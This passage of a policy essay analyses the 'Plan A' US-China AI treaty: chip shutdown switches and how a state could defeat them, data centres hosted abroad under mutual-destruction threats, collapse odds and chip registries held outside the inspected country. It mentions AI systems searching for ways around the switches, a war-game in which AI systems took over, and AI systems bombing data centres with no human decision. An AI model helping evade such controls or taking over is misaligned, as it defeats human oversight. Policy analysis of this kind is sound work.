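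### How the owner could defeat the switch

Developers have made little progress. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years. In July 2026, Scott Alexander still put the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Money is probably not the obstacle. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team estimates that verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

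Security is harder, because the state that wants to break the shutdown mechanism has the chips. It could ruin a thousand of them while learning how to bypass the mechanism on the rest. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced government. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, adds that a state could disable the mechanism in secret before it left the agreement, perhaps with millions of expert-level AI systems searching for weaknesses. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with such searches.

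While the agreement lasted, inspectors could test the switches by withholding permits from a random sample of chips. If a state had disabled one switch in ten, the chance that all 50 chips in a sample would stop on command would be about 0.5%. The test would miss an alteration that left the switch working until the day the state left the agreement.

A working switch also endangers the state that accepts it, because a rival could use it for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China might shut down everyone's chips if its own economy relied on them less than America's did, or might refuse the arrangement for fear that an erratic American president would trigger the switch.

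### Plan A and data centres abroad

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China declare their chips, pause the training of new models and negotiate. Training then resumes, but leading companies must publish their algorithms and research activity, though not their model weights. Each country regulates its own companies. The two governments jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities and hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of 2030.

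Both countries keep building data centres throughout, partly because safety research needs compute. That makes a collapse more dangerous. Davidson calculates from the project's figures that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, would run about five times as fast with each tenfold increase. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

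Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", a name adapted from nuclear deterrence. Chips built after the deal would need regular coded messages from the rival country and would be kept within reach of its army. In the arrangement quoted by the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, and the hosts receive payments, jobs and a share of the AI economy. If the deal dissolved, Chinese forces would move on the sites in Mongolia, and the Americans there would destroy their chips to prevent their capture. The same would happen at the Chinese sites in Canada, with the roles reversed.

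Kokotajlo presents putting US data centres in Mongolia as the less bloody option, because China would have to fire missiles at the outskirts of Washington to destroy data centres in northern Virginia. Some people told the team that the United States would never build its data centres in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would distrust a technical switch that somebody might hack. Plan A therefore includes both the foreign sites and the switch.

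Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal, so destroying the rest would roughly restore the old balance. By Davidson's account, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, but after mutual destruction they would have 80% and 8%.

Article V of the online draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would gather chips in declared sites, which would make them easier to destroy if a member persists in violations. It does not require the sites to be far from cities, on the grounds that data centres are often near cities already and that an attacker could probably shut them down without much other damage.

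### The estimate that the deal would collapse

According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Friedman does not explain the basis for this figure. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 23% over a four-year presidency.

Two of the five past agreements, the Agreed Framework and the Iran deal, lost a main party within ten years of taking effect. A third, New START, lost its inspections after nine years. As a rough comparison, then, 40% of the agreements collapsed or were seriously impaired within ten years, or 60% if New START's loss of inspections counts as serious impairment. However, these five were chosen because they broke down, and the list leaves out longer-lived agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Plan A would also demand far more of its members than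 any of the five did. The historical record is therefore compatible with the 48% figure but cannot confirm it.

The project has also tested the idea in role-playing games. Of about 100 games, around ten began with the United States and China already willing to make a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others, but Kokotajlo recalls roughly two that failed in a similar way. In one, governments restricted compute without opening up the research, so safety work made little progress for several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, development sped ahead, and AI systems took over. There were too few games to estimate a probability, and the players decided how a new president would behave. Still, the failure resembles what happened to the Iran deal, which a new American president left before it had brought any lasting change in Iran's programme.

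The plan was designed with the expectation that the agreement would collapse. Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, cites New START and the Iran deal as reasons to achieve the agreement's purpose within a decade or two.

### Whether anyone would destroy the chips

Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence keeps the United States from attacking Russia because Russia would attack it in return. By the same logic, China would not destroy America's data centres because America would then destroy China's, so the threat of retaliation would protect the state that broke the agreement.

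Destruction would also have to extend beyond data centres. A state that kept its chip factories and advanced robots could soon replace what it had lost, so Plan A would put those where the rival could destroy them too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and doubts that any government would do it. Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls on its chips is a smaller example of the resistance a government would face. Even a few days' hesitation could be too long, because the state that broke the deal could use that time to copy its model weights elsewhere.

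Kokotajlo accepts that the cost would be huge and sees that as an advantage, because it should stop governments from using the threat in a trade dispute. In Kokotajlo's example, the deal has worked for several years when a new president who favours AI takes office. American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely, and the president lets them try. Other governments destroy the data centres if they are frightened enough, or let the project proceed if they think it will probably go well. Kokotajlo considers even letting it proceed an improvement on the present, because the world would have had several years to prepare.

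That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but making it means accepting much of Davidson's point. The design would not hold a new government to the limits unless its rival was prepared to wreck both economies. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, says in a supplement summarised by hardlyworking1 that building more data centres is a good idea only if fast growth brings large benefits, monitoring is reliable and mutual destruction is reliable.

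Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a state that breaks the treaty, with no human decision. This would remove human hesitation, but the systems would need an unmistakable signal to act on. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. An automatic system acting on such disputed evidence could destroy two economies by mistake.

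The more practical alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI advance slowly through better software. If the agreement then collapsed, there would be no enormous stock of chips ready to use. Davidson also argues that governments could easily switch from this plan to Plan A later, whereas switching the other way would mean destroying valuable equipment. Kokotajlo calls the idea very reasonable but objects that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra compute would let companies use safer, less efficient methods. Davidson's version looks stronger for an agreement that must outlast the government that signed it, because a new president could order existing chips into use within days but would need years to build new ones.

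### Seizure and first strikes

Friedman makes a different objection, that putting valuable data centres within a rival's reach could invite pre-emption, seizure or sabotage, or lead an owner to destroy them in a false alarm. Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons in submarines so that an enemy cannot gain by attacking first, whereas Plan A deliberately leaves the data centres exposed.

According to the paper, the owner would destroy the chips before an attacker could arrive to seize them. Attacking first would not prevent retaliation either, because losing data centres, unlike losing missile silos, does not disarm their owner. If China took the sites in Mongolia, the United States could still stop sending coded messages to China's chips and march on the sites in Canada.

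The pressure to use the data centres before losing them, which Friedman calls the "use-it-or-lose-it" problem, is harder to counter. An American president who expected to lose the data centres in Mongolia next month could start a forbidden training run in them tonight. The problem gets worse as the agreement ages, because the run would take less time. On Davidson's figures, it might take two weeks to produce superintelligence in 2033, and in 2040 it could finish before anybody had agreed on what was happening.

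The owner might also defend its sites. Davidson imagines a state disrupting its enemy's military operations while it flies in troops to protect its data centres. Davidson would bar each power from having a military presence near its own data centres. The scheme is harder still with more than two leading powers. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States could not stop a European project without China's help, and the Europeans and Chinese might be working together.

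Kokotajlo says that if Canada refused to host the data centres, other countries would probably volunteer, because a host would gain money and some power over them. Friedman expects such countries to bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees, which would slow the negotiations and give a later government more parties it could come into dispute with. Companies are already putting advanced data centres abroad for commercial reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that these investments could create dependencies that are costly or impossible to reverse.

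### Records that survive an exit

The recordings from Iran's centrifuge workshops stayed in Iran, where inspectors could not reach them, but the IAEA kept its own list of tagged uranium cylinders and could still check it. This suggests that inspectors of AI chips should have their records outside the inspected country before any party leaves the agreement.

A data centre's log of what its chips did is the most sensitive record, because it could reveal a company's methods. The company could keep the log and give an outside body only a fingerprint of it, a short code that a standard mathematical function calculates from the whole file. If 10,000 chips each produce one entry an hour, a month's log has 7.2 million entries, but its fingerprint fits on one line. Changing even one entry would produce a different code. Years later, a new government could open the log and prove that nobody had altered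 it since the fingerprint was made. Inspectors could then investigate an old accusation, which nobody could do for Russia's missile tests of 2008. The fingerprint cannot show that the log was originally accurate, so inspectors would still need to check samples while they had access.

A chip registry is less secret and more useful to copy. It would list each chip's serial number, maker, delivery date and site. A neutral country or an international agency would hold a duplicate, and manufacturers could keep adding new deliveries after a member left. Some of this information already exists. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

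Suppose a state had 2 million chips when it left the agreement, and foreign manufacturers recorded another million sent to it over the next four years. Returning inspectors would expect to find 3 million. If they counted 2.7 million in working order and the remains of 200,000 broken ones, 100,000 would be missing, as many as Koopmanschap and Barten thought a state might be able to hide. Without the earlier count, the inspectors would know only about the chips they found. Even with it, they could miss chips that the state had smuggled in or made at home.

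The earlier count has to be recent. A final inventory during the notice period would be ideal, but a hostile government might refuse it, and the INF Treaty's notice period bound neither side in practice. Regular inventories would be safer. If a country's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a three-month-old count would cover about 71% of its compute, and a six-month-old one would cover half.

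Iraq could not document the weapons it had destroyed, and many officials concluded that it still had them. A chip registry would therefore need to record broken and scrapped chips as carefully as new ones. A list of sites could also help an attacker choose targets, which is one reason Iran may now be withholding information. To reduce that risk, the outside body could hold serial numbers and totals but leave the addresses with the owner until inspections resumed.

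Even perfect records would stop when a state left the treaty. They could not show what it trained afterwards or whether it had copied its model weights.

### What a state might accept

| Design | What it would prevent | What it would only record | Main reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that need permits | Large training runs after exit, until the owner breaks the hardware | Which chips had valid permits, and when | A rival could shut down part of the economy |
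| Data centres within a rival's reach | Use of the newer chips, if the rival is willing to destroy them | Nothing by itself | Exposure to seizure, and loss of control over the sites |
| Records held abroad | Nothing | The number of chips and their declared use up to exit | The records could reveal secrets or targets |

Washington would find it hardest to accept a foreign switch on American chips. A National Institute for Public Policy analysis (NIPP, 2026) argues that China is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else down. Davidson, who broadly sympathises with Plan A, also worries that it would bring China almost level in compute and algorithms. Beijing might not want the deal either. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, China leads in so many other industries that it may not believe a few months' lag in AI threatens it.

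The same post objects that Plan A lacks a procedure for settling disputes before anybody destroys anything. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain and threaten each other by telephone. Without such a procedure, each government would have to trust every future leader of the other country with a switch that could cripple its economy. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better one.

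Permits might be more acceptable if they covered only new chips and if a neutral signatory could keep civilian work running. Even then, a government would have reason to refuse them, because they are designed to make it give up control that it could not easily recover.

Keeping records is much less demanding, and a government could start before any treaty existed. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling can block an agreement that both sides want, because a government cannot declare chips whose location it doesn't know. For declaring chips, it matters more that Beijing knows where the chips in China are than that Washington does. A domestic registry would therefore be useful to a country that might want an agreement later, even if it kept the list secret until then.
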